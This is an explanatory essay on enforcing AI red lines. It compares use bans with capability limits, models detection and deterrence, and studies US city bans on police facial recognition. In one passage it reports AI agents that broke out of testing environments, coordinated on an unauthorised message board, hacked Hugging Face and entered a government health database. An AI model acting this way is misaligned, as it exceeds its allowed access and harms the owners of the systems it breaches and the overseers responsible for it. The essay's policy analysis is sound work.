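# Why bans on visible uses of AI are easier to enforce than limits on capabilities inside laboratories

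## What does it mean for a breach of an AI red line to be observable?

An AI red line is a rule that forbids an AI use, behaviour or capability outright, whatever its benefits. Most AI regulation instead lets a company or public agency go ahead if it manages the risks. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. It bans, for example, building face databases by scraping photographs from the internet and using software to read employees' emotions. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) traces such prohibitions back to the beginnings of AI governance and the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, which ruled out secret profiling and the scoring of citizens and called for the shutdown of any system no longer under human control. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance.

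A use ban is a red line on what people do with AI. A capability limit is a red line on what a model is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A common claim is that governments can enforce use bans but not capability limits, because outsiders can see only breaches of use bans. For example, police who scan faces in a street do so in front of the people they scan, but a company whose unreleased model has learnt to copy itself to other computers need not tell anyone. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what counts as seeing a breach and on whether the red lines people have proposed fit these two categories.

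### Two lists of proposed red lines

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a forum for senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, issued a statement from Beijing. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines, which differ in what they restrict. Two restrict what a system is "able to" do. It should not be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, or to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. A third restricts conduct, forbidding a system to "take actions" that unduly increase its power. A fourth restricts a system's effect on other people, since no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Under the fifth, no system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about how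 likely or how able it is to cross the other four, because those lines are worth little if the system can defeat the checks on them.

The scientists also wanted governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability, so that each state would know about the most advanced AI within its borders. They put the burden of proof on developers.

The better-known list, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, came eighteen months later. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, along with over 90 organisations. The organisers don't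 endorse any particular red line, but they give examples of uses and behaviours that could be banned. The uses are handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and systems that pass themselves off as human. The behaviours cover systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, systems capable of replicating themselves without authorisation, and systems that nobody can switch off once control is lost.

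With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have reached no such agreement. This autumn's declarations also fall short of the organisers' lesser goal, which was either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. In September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Nobody signed for the United States or China. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to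 control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). His summit with Xi Jinping the same week produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a date for further talks (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026).

In November, signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA says it lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not join. Two weeks later, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to a message from President Macron relayed in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*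 (2026). The message was for a summit in Barbados, where António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), so even this softer instrument would arrive most of a year after the Global Call's deadline. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would mean agreeing on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). States therefore still have to agree on verification, which is any process that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping a rule.

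### A use, a behaviour and a capability

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe AI behaviours as "what the AI systems can do". This conflates what a system does, which is an event with a time and a place, with what it can do, which is a property it has even when nothing happens. A bridge can likewise be too weak for lorries on a day when no lorry crosses it. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, The Future Society's account of a closed-door meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, distinguishes the two and lists three possible targets: use cases, behaviours and capabilities.

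Suppose a company trains a model that could talk someone with little training through the hard steps of making a biological weapon, but nobody has asked it to. Specialists call this capability weapons uplift, meaning that the model gives someone trying to make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon more ability than other available means would. The model already breaches a limit on that capability, although nothing has happened that anyone could witness. If a customer then asks for help and the model answers, that behaviour leaves a record in the company's own logs. If the customer follows the advice, orders materials and rents a room to work in, that is a use of the model, and suppliers, landlords and police might notice it.

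A model's capability, its conduct and its user's conduct do not always match. A model that could help build a weapon but is trained to refuse shows no sign of the capability until somebody finds a wording that gets round the refusal. Another model may answer such requests but only repeat what any textbook contains, so its help gives no uplift. A patient person might also assemble a weapon from a hundred answers that each looked harmless. A ban on the person's conduct would cover that case, but a rule about the model's conduct might not.

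Those who draft red lines can therefore choose what a rule targets, and that choice matters more than the rule's subject. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the policy site OECD.AI, gives two versions of a red line against the same harm. The first forbids anyone to deploy AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, even if the system is capable of it. The second requires developers to build systems that are unable to conduct public surveillance, even when a user asks for it as part of a legitimate task. The article classes the second as a line on behaviour, but a requirement that a system be unable to do something is a limit on capability, and it is much more demanding than the first.

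Whether outsiders can observe a model's misbehaviour depends partly on where it happens. During internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside its own organisation before or without releasing it publicly, a misbehaving model may affect only the developer's own machines. If it reaches someone else's machines, the victim has its own logs. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes two cases in which models' abilities led to breaches of other people's computers. In July 2026 a swarm of agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

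Outsiders can therefore detect some forbidden capabilities and miss some forbidden uses. Anyone with an account can test a released model for a forbidden ability, though such testing is difficult, and an employer can use forbidden software on its staff in private. The hard case for enforcement is a capability of a model that only its developer can access.

### A good red line on paper

Proposals for AI red lines have said more about how to draft them than about how anyone would notice a breach. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight fellow members of a council on the future of AI describe three desirable properties of a red line. Clarity means that the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that a violation does severe harm and plainly offends against shared norms. Universality means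 that the rule applies alike across contexts, places and times. *AI red lines* then lists nine candidates and concedes that some do not fully meet these criteria. Advice on weapons of mass destruction, for instance, is hard to define because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

Observability is not one of the three. Measurability comes closest, but it leaves open who does the measuring, and a developer with access to the model may be able to measure something that no regulator, rival or journalist can. The council members' own examples show that a breach can have one property without the other. Defamation happens in front of an audience, but its definition varies between legal systems. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* treats self-replication as one of the easier lines to define because it involves identifiable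 actions and outcomes, yet a model could copy itself across a company's own servers without anyone outside the company knowing.

One reply, on which the OECD.AI article relies, is that regulators need not catch anyone breaching a behavioural red line, because developers would have to prove in advance that their systems will stay within it, as the operator of a nuclear plant must before switching it on. The article doubts that makers of today's large language models could do so ("probably they cannot"). The World Economic Forum article likewise expects penalties after the event for forbidden uses, and a mixture of penalties and pre-deployment requirements for forbidden behaviours. A regulator who can withhold a licence only has to find unlicensed models, without working out which ones are dangerous. But someone still has to notice a developer who trains a model, uses it internally and never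 applies for a licence, and someone has to judge whether the proof is good enough when a developer does apply.

### Four tests of observability

Observability is how likely a breach is to leave evidence that reaches someone outside the party that committed it. For a penalty to follow, the evidence must also be good enough to act on. Four questions cover the path from breach to penalty:

1. Does the breach leave a trace outside the party that commits it?
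2. Does the trace reach someone with a reason to report it?
3. Can anyone attribute the breach, that is, show who committed it to a standard that justifies a penalty?
4. Can an authority prove the breach without the violator's cooperation?

Even when a breach happens in public, the part that the law forbids can stay out of view. Live facial recognition software, for example, compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list as they are filmed. Passers-by can see the camera but not the comparison, and the camera looks the same whether or not the software is running. This helps to explain how police in New Orleans could use the software covertly.

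Evidence of a breach helps enforcement only if it reaches someone who objects. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes meet this condition, since the person pictured has every reason to complain once the image circulates. The Future Society notes that Ofcom, the British media regulator, and the European Commission have opened formal investigations into major AI companies over products that generate sexualised deepfakes of children. Most people whose photographs are scraped into a face database never find out. Office workers monitored by emotion-reading software may well find out, but they would have to report the firm that pays their wages. Staff at an AI laboratory are in a similar position, and they often own shares in the company too.

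Forbidden capabilities inside a laboratory are usually harder to observe than banned uses, but they are easier to attribute. If an unreleased model has a forbidden ability, the laboratory that built it is the only possible culprit. The operator of an app that makes fake nude images of people may hide behind a chain of shell companies, and an armed drone may belong to any of several forces that fly the same type.

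Several highly visible breaches are hard to prove without the accused party's cooperation. Everybody can see the crater that an autonomous weapon leaves, but the evidence of whether a human approved the target is in the attacker's software and command records. A ban on training models above a threshold of computing power has a similar problem. The threshold is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the capability the rule is meant to limit. A large data centre and its electricity supply are hard to hide, but an outside observer can't tell whether the chips are doing one enormous training run or a thousand small jobs. To prove that a model provides weapons uplift, an inspector would need the model itself and would still have to work out how to test it.

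Each of the four questions builds on the ones before it, so modest weaknesses add up. If each step succeeds four times in five when the earlier ones have, all four succeed only about two times in five.

### The claim in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim about visible and hidden breaches has four premises, the last of which should follow from the others:

1. Under competition, a ban holds only if those with a motive to break it expect others to find the breach.
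2. Public conduct leaves cheap evidence in the hands of outsiders.
3. Capabilities inside a laboratory do not.
4. Use bans therefore outlast capability limits.

Competitive pressure matters to the first premise because it gives companies, agencies and states a motive to break rules. It is the gain they expect from breaking a rule that their rivals keep, or the loss they expect from keeping a rule that their rivals break. A small chance of a penalty will not outweigh strong pressure. When the pressure is weak, people may keep a rule that nobody checks, because they agree with it or would gain little by breaking it. Any ban that has survived strong pressure even though breaches were unlikely to be detected would count against the premise.

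The second and third premises are about evidence. Covert use of a banned system would weaken the second. Leaks from laboratories would weaken the third, and these can happen when employees talk, companies publish the results of their own tests, or AI agents turn up on other organisations' servers. Neither premise has to hold in every case, but the difference in how observable the two kinds of breach are must be large and lasting.

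The fourth premise does not strictly follow. The first gives only a necessary condition for a ban to hold, so a ban can meet it and still fail. An authority may see every breach and decline to act, or set a fine so small that violators treat it as a running cost. Together, the first and third premises imply that limits on hidden capabilities will not hold under competition, but nothing in the list implies that use bans will hold. That conclusion also depends on some authority having both the power and the will to punish the breaches it sees, and on the temptation to breach being roughly equal for uses and capabilities. The second assumption is doubtful, because the gain from having the most capable model in the world may be much larger than the gain from scanning faces outside a shop. In that case, capability limits could fail first even if every breach were public.

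### Eight predictions

The table below turns the four tests into forecasts for eight red lines. The ratings are based only on the nature of each breach, not on how well enforcement has gone. Capabilities are rated as they stand before release, inside the developer's organisation. Autonomous replication means a system's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human approval. A "yes" earns two points, "partly" one and "no" none. Because weakness on a single test can make a red line fail, the ranking is by lowest rating first, then by total points. Rank 1 is the red line most likely to last. A red line has lasted if it remains in force, has not been weakened, and those it binds either comply or are penalised for breaking it.

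The two capability limits rank last on these tests, as is commonly claimed, but some use bans also do poorly. The ban on emotion recognition at work ties with the compute threshold, and the ban on autonomous weapons scores "no" on proof. These two bans can help show whether use bans endure because they concern uses or because people can see and prove a breach, two explanations that otherwise predict much the same thing.

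| Red line | Kind | Trace outside? | Reaches someone with a reason to report? | Attributable? | Provable without cooperation? | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps that undress people in images | Use ban | Yes: the images circulate | Yes: the person shown | Partly: operators can hide | Yes: anyone can try the app | 1 |
| Live facial recognition | Use ban | Partly: cameras show, matching does not | Yes: people stopped, their lawyers | Yes: whoever runs the cameras | Partly: contracts and court files | 2 |
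| Face scraping | Use ban | Partly: requests in websites' logs | Partly: websites notice, people rarely do | Yes: whoever sells the database | Partly: search results show source photographs | 3 |
| Autonomous weapons | Use ban | Yes: the strike | Yes: the side under attack | Partly: several forces may fly the same drone | No: targeting records stay with the attacker | 4 |
| Emotion recognition at work | Use ban | Partly: staff may notice the software | Partly: staff fear for their jobs | Yes: the employer | No: the settings sit on the employer's systems | 5= |
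| Training above a compute threshold | Proxy for a capability | Partly: buildings, power, chip orders | Partly: suppliers and rivals | Yes: the developer or data-centre owner | No: needs records of the run | 5= |
| Weapons uplift | Capability limit | No | No: only staff know | Yes: the developer | No: needs access to the model | 7= |
| Autonomous replication | Capability limit | No, until a copy gets out | No: only staff know | Yes: the developer | No: needs access to the model | 7= |

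## How does the chance of being caught decide whether a ban survives competition?

The chance of discovery needed for a ban to survive competition depends on what a violator stands to gain and lose, and simple models can quantify it. A firm that answers to a regulator risks a fine, but two rival states, or two laboratories without a common regulator, can only threaten each other.

### One firm and a regulator

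The usual starting point is the work of the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the chance of catching an offender as something that a government buys with its spending on police and courts. As for the offender, Becker assumed that people break the law if they expect to get more out of it than the same time and resources would bring them elsewhere. A firm that cares only about its average profit will then comply if

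q × F ≥ G

where q is the chance that the regulator detects the breach, F is the fine and G is the firm's gain from breaking the rule.

The EU's AI Act caps fines at 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and at 3% for most other breaches. For a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fines are €700 million and €300 million. The higher fine deters a breach worth €100 million if the chance of detection is at least 100/700, or about 14%. With the lower fine, the chance must be at least about 33%. Neither fine deters a breach worth €1 billion, because a firm certain to pay the higher one would still gain €300 million.

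This last result assumes that the firm keeps its gain. If the authority can take the gain away as well, the condition becomes q × (F + G) ≥ G, and the 7% fine deters even the billion-euro breach once the chance of detection reaches about 59%. Whether an authority can do this depends on the breach. It can order a shop to switch off its cameras and delete its face database, but it can't easily take back research that a laboratory did using a forbidden model.

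In the formula, doubling the fine F has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection q. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more. If that is true of companies too, a regulator should worry more about a low chance of detection than a small fine. The formula also assumes that whoever decides to break the rule bears the cost. A manager who earns a bonus for launching a product this year may have left by the time the company is fined. But a firm may comply even without the threat of a fine, because it would lose customers or staff if a breach became public.

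### What a fixed budget buys

The cost of each check limits how many sites a regulator can inspect on a fixed budget. Suppose it has €10 million a year to police a ban on live facial recognition at 10,000 sites with cameras. If a check costs €5,000 and always finds any breach, the budget pays for 2,000 checks and q is 20%, enough for the 7% fine to deter a breach worth €100 million. If inspectors have to examine the software and its logs, and a check costs €50,000, q falls to 2%. Raising it to 14% would take a budget of about €71 million a year.

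The regulator has to choose which sites to inspect at random, or at least unpredictably, because violators plan around inspections. Mathematicians who study arms control call this an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspector who looks for a scheme that will induce the other side to behave legally, on the assumption that any violation is planned strategically.

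The same arithmetic gives a higher q for capability limits than one might expect. Suppose that ten developers each have four unreleased models and that a capability evaluation, a test meant to show whether a model can do a given dangerous task, costs €2 million. That is 400 times the price of the cheap camera check, but €10 million still pays for evaluations of five of the forty models, so q is 12.5% if the tests never miss anything. The small number of developers makes up for much of the cost of checking them. However, the regulator must know that all forty models exist.

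Public complaints can do more to enforce a use ban than a bigger budget. If people complain about half of all illegal camera systems and inspectors find a fifth of the rest, the chance of being caught, q, rises from 20% to 60%, leaving aside the cost of following up complaints. The public can't see an unreleased model, so the regulator has to rely on its own inspections or on the developer's staff.

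Verification is also harder when an inspection would expose secrets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check them against the redacted evidence. Inspections between states can also expose military secrets, so a government may refuse even a cheap one.

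### Two rivals without a regulator

Suppose two developers in different countries agree not to build a certain capability. In each round, each developer either holds back or races. Its payoff is T if it races alone, R if both hold back, P if both race, and S if it holds back alone, where T > R > P > S. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back than if both raced.

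Repetition gives them a way out, because each can threaten to race in future if the other cheats now. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. Let q be the chance that its rival detects cheating at the end of a round. Both follow a simple strategy of holding back until they detect cheating and racing for ever afterwards. The condition for restraint then follows in three steps:

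1. Permanent restraint is worth R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − d).
2. A developer that cheats once gets T now. With probability q its rival finds out and both race from then on, which is worth P/(1 − d) from the next round. With probability 1 − q the rival notices nothing and restraint continues, which is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is therefore worth T + d[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − d).
3. Restraint holds if it is worth at least as much as cheating. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and collecting terms gives dq(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R), or

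q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / [d(R − P)]

The threshold is the one-off gain from cheating divided by the loss from the race that follows. It is the same for a developer that plans to cheat in every round until its rival notices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) makes the same comparison for sellers who secretly agree to keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other loses future profits only if the other detects it.

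With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the chance of detection must be at least 11% to deter cheating when the prize is T = 5, and at least 50% when T = 12. In the second case, restraint is worth 3/0.1 = 30, and cheating is worth 12 now plus 0.9 times the average of 10 (if caught) and 30 (if not), which is also 30. For T = 25 the formula gives 122%, which means cheating would pay more than restraint even if detection were certain.

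The threshold is also very sensitive to d:

| Payoff from cheating alone (T) | Detection needed if d = 0.8 | If d = 0.9 | If d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 11% | 5% |
| 12 | Impossible (113%) | 50% | 24% |
| 25 | Impossible (275%) | Impossible (122%) | 58% |

A developer that expects the race to end within a couple of years has a low d, because its rival will have few later rounds in which to punish it. That belief is more plausible for the most advanced AI capabilities than for face scanning, and T may be larger there too, so a capability limit could need much better monitoring than a use ban does. Another remedy is to lower T instead of raising q. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) in effect considers this option when it examines which kind of agreement would add least to the first defector's chance of winning the race.

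The threat of a race deters a laboratory only if it prefers joint restraint to racing, so the argument needs R, the payoff when both hold back, to be larger than P, the payoff when both race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player earns 2 per round if both develop unsafely and only 1 if both develop safely, so on those payoffs alone both would prefer to race. The experiment poses a dilemma only because unsafe development also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who always play safe can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Joint restraint is therefore better only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Two laboratories under identical monitoring could behave differently if one thinks the risk is 5% and the other thinks it is 30%.

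### False alarms

The analysis so far has assumed that a test's only possible error is missing a breach. Real tests also flag honest parties, who make up a larger share of those flagged when cheating is rare. Suppose a ban applies to 1,000 parties, 2% of whom cheat, and a test catches 90% of cheats but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test flags 18 of the 20 cheats and 49 of the 980 honest parties, so only 18 of the 67 flagged parties, or about 27%, are cheats.

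An authority that fined all 67 flagged parties would mostly punish innocent ones. It would also weaken the deterrent, because honest firms would face a 5% chance of a fine and cheating would raise that chance by 85 percentage points instead of 90. Fining only parties that also fail a second, independent test of the same quality would reduce the number flagged to about 19, some 87% of them cheats, although the share of cheats that escape would rise from 10% to 19%. But two tests are independent only if they fail for different reasons, and two capability evaluations that rely on similar questions may well make the same mistakes.

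The 90% also depends on what the violator does. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing to cases where someone is trying to fool the tester. A violator will look for the breach that the test is worst at finding.

False alarms can destroy an agreement between rivals even when both sides are keeping it. If each side has a 5% chance per round of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. If any alarm led both sides to race for ever, restraint would last about ten rounds on average. The rivals could instead agree to race for only a few rounds and then try again. That would reduce the harm from mistakes, but it would also weaken the punishment for cheating, so the agreement would need a higher chance of detection to survive.

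### Detection that comes too late

*Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) points out that the two error rates are enough to describe a test only if the players do not care when a violation is detected. In a race they care a lot, because if a government discovers a forbidden model only after its rival has used it to gain a decisive lead, it is too late to act.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds this into a model of an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. A country that catches its rival advancing in secret can restart its own programme, but this helps only if it discovers the cheating within a response window. For the country that is behind, this window is roughly the time it would need to catch up with the paused leader. In the letters used above, Gan's illustrative payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1. A country that cheats gets P if its rival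 finds out in time and T if not, so cheating brings no gain on average if the chance of timely detection is at least (T − R)/(T − P), or about 32%.

Timing also explains why no level of monitoring could deter cheating for a large prize in the repeated game. The cheat kept the prize, T, for one round even if its rival was certain to find out. In Gan's model, timely detection takes the prize away, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is always below 100%. With T = 25 and the same payoffs, the required chance falls from an impossible 122% in the repeated game to 92% in Gan's model. A ban on a very valuable capability may therefore hold only if monitors can find a breach before the cheat benefits from it.

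Even so, deterrence is weaker than prevention, because at Gan's threshold of 32%, a country that cheated anyway would not be caught 68% of the time.

The time available to respond also shrinks during the pause, because computing power keeps growing and a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. In Gan's example, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months in the example it costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control.

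METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a cheat improved at that rate while its rival stood still, its models could handle tasks about three times as long as the rival's if it went undetected for six months, and about ten times as long after a year. Annual inspections, which might suit a chemical plant, therefore look slow for AI.

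This is only a rough guide to how much delay an agreement can tolerate. The trend seems fairly solid. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the measure, METR timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

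It is harder to say what a doubling of an AI's time horizon means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. A model's progress on software tasks also may not match its progress towards weapons uplift or autonomous replication. And a doubling time doesn't show when a lead becomes irreversible, which is what a treaty's inspectors would most need to know.

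Rivals may learn what a model can do only when its developer releases it, so delays in detection matter for internal deployment. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that see each other's progress after a fixed lag. Advancing faster than safety research risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is low, the firms can't sustain restraint at any lag. When it is moderate, they can if the lag is short enough, because a longer lag lets a firm that races in secret build a larger lead, which it keeps after its rival finds out. When the risk is high, restraint can hold however long the lag is, because racing would endanger a firm's own profits.

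That last case is an exception to the claim's first premise, because a ban holds there even though no one expects to detect a breach in time. The ban holds only if firms believe that the danger is large and that they would suffer from it themselves. A developer might believe this of a system that escapes human control, but is less likely to believe it of a model that helps a stranger make a weapon, since most of that harm would fall on other people.

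A modest improvement in monitoring doesn't guarantee more restraint, and can even do harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop developing but can't start again, and each is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If detection is slow, both may race forever, because neither can expect its rival to respond soon if it stops. With somewhat faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When trust is moderate, this can remove the outcome in which both stop at once, until detection becomes fast enough to restore it.

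### Penalties that nobody imposes

All these thresholds depend on detection leading to punishment, except in the high-risk case where firms hold back for their own safety. Between rivals, punishing a cheat means returning to a dangerous race, so the injured party will do it only if it prefers racing to letting the cheat win. In Gan's example it does, because racing is worth 1.0 to the injured country and waiting only 0.6. But the country would prefer to wait if it cared less about strategic control or thought the race much more dangerous, and a rival that understood this could cheat openly.

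Regulators may not fine every breach they detect, for example because they lack the staff for a long court case or face a government that wants to protect a domestic company. If an authority fines only a share i of the breaches it detects, the firm complies when q × i × F ≥ G. For the breach worth €100 million and the fine of €700 million, an authority that punishes half of what it detects must detect 29% of breaches, instead of 14%, to deter the firm. If it punishes one in ten, the firm pays €70 million on average even for a breach that everybody sees, so it still profits from breaking the ban.

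## Have city bans on police facial recognition held?

American cities began banning police facial recognition in 2019, so there are now several years of evidence on whether officers comply. Outsiders should find it easy to detect violations by the police, who must answer requests for public records and whose work often ends up in court. If outsiders can't catch the police breaking a ban on use, they will probably struggle to catch private companies too.

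### Searching a photograph and scanning a street

Police use facial recognition in two ways. Live recognition checks passers-by against a watch list. In a still search, a detective uses software to compare an image of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera near the crime, with a database of mug shots, driving-licence photographs or pictures from social media.

When police search for a match to a still image, they do it on a computer in an office, possibly in another town, where bystanders can't see it. Live recognition needs cameras in the street, but few people realise what those cameras can do. In New Orleans, about 200 of the 5,000 cameras on a private network can recognise faces, and most people on Bourbon Street seemed unaware of this when a reporter visited for Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans* (2025). A ban on both uses therefore covers activity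 that the public either can't see or is unlikely to recognise.

### The spread of the bans

On 14 May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to make the city the first in America to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans the same year. In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, passed a ban that also covered restaurants, shops and other private premises open to the public.

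The Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted bans on police use in 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont, as Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it* reported in May 2024. A year later it listed four states (Maryland, Montana, Vermont and Virginia) and at least 19 cities elsewhere that explicitly bar their police from live recognition. This is the latest available count, and it depends on what qualifies as a ban. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) adds Utah and Maine to the states that ban or otherwise do not allow indiscriminate live scanning.

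Some of the bans have since ended or been weakened. New Orleans reversed its ban in 2022, less than two years after passing it. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras took effect in 2020 and was set to last only three years. In San Francisco, voters approved Proposition E in March 2024, which lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before they ask the supervisors to approve a policy for it. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) argues that the city's ban has been "undercut into ineffectuality". The San Francisco Administrative Code still prohibits facial recognition, however, and officers did more serious damage to the ban by getting other agencies to run searches for them.

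### Asking the neighbours

The first known case in San Francisco came to light in September 2020. Police had circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun and asked for help identifying him. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies that the city's ban does not bind, replied with a name from its facial recognition software. The police said several officers had already recognised the man. A spokesman told The Markup that the department would not be able to use such identifications in future (*Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*).

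In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had outsourced at least five facial recognition searches, some to the intelligence centre and others to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None produced a match. The department admitted to getting round the ban six times and blamed two officers for most of the violations, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. The police faced no known consequences from the city.

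Police in Austin, Texas, asked the force in Leander, a suburb with no ban, to run facial recognition searches at least 13 times. A Leander officer ran several of the searches on his department's account with Clearview AI, which built its face database by scraping photographs from the internet, and emailed most of the results back. Some of the searches led to arrests.

The bans differ a good deal in what they permit officers to do with results from outside:

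| City | Results supplied by others |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | Allowed if receipt is unintentional, the department did not ask for them and it logs them in an annual report |
| Berkeley | Allowed if "not intentionally solicited" |
| Pittsburgh | The ban does not affect technology that another government body operates |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Allowed from other police agencies but not from businesses, according to the police |
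| Northampton, Massachusetts | Allowed from both, according to the police chief; a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says the law has no such exception |
| Austin | Banned, along with the searches themselves, with certain exceptions |

Berkeley's wording comes from an amendment (City of Berkeley, 2019). Pittsburgh's exception is so broad that one councillor, who voted for the ban under protest, told his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." When The Markup examined 17 bans, officials in six of the cities said loopholes effectively let police obtain facial recognition results.

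Even the narrower exceptions leave room for evasion. The director of the regional intelligence centre told The Markup that the centre runs a facial recognition search whenever it receives a request to identify someone. An officer who sends it a photograph and asks only "who is this?" can therefore expect a search without requesting one. Whether that counts as soliciting the result depends on what the officer knew, which is hard to prove from an email.

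But loopholes can't be the whole explanation. Austin's rule covers "information obtained" from facial recognition, yet its officers contacted police in neighbouring Leander specifically to request searches. They could do this because Leander's police had the software and were willing to use it for them.

San Francisco's rules also provide little punishment. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) sets no fine. It lets anyone affected by a violation sue the city for a court order, but only after giving the city notice and 30 days to correct the problem. A department that has run a forbidden search can keep what it learnt, promise not to run another and argue that it has corrected the violation.

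Secure Justice, a non-profit whose director helped draft the original law, sued in July 2024. The director said the police had ignored every such notice before then. The group argues that the violations go well beyond the six that police admit. Its suit was still pending in autumn 2025, when three supervisors proposed to stop courts awarding legal fees to people who win cases under the law. Supervisor Matt Dorsey said the fees encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits", according to The Voice of San Francisco. The change would also make it more expensive for outsiders to enforce the ban, which the city had not enforced itself.

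### The New Orleans cameras

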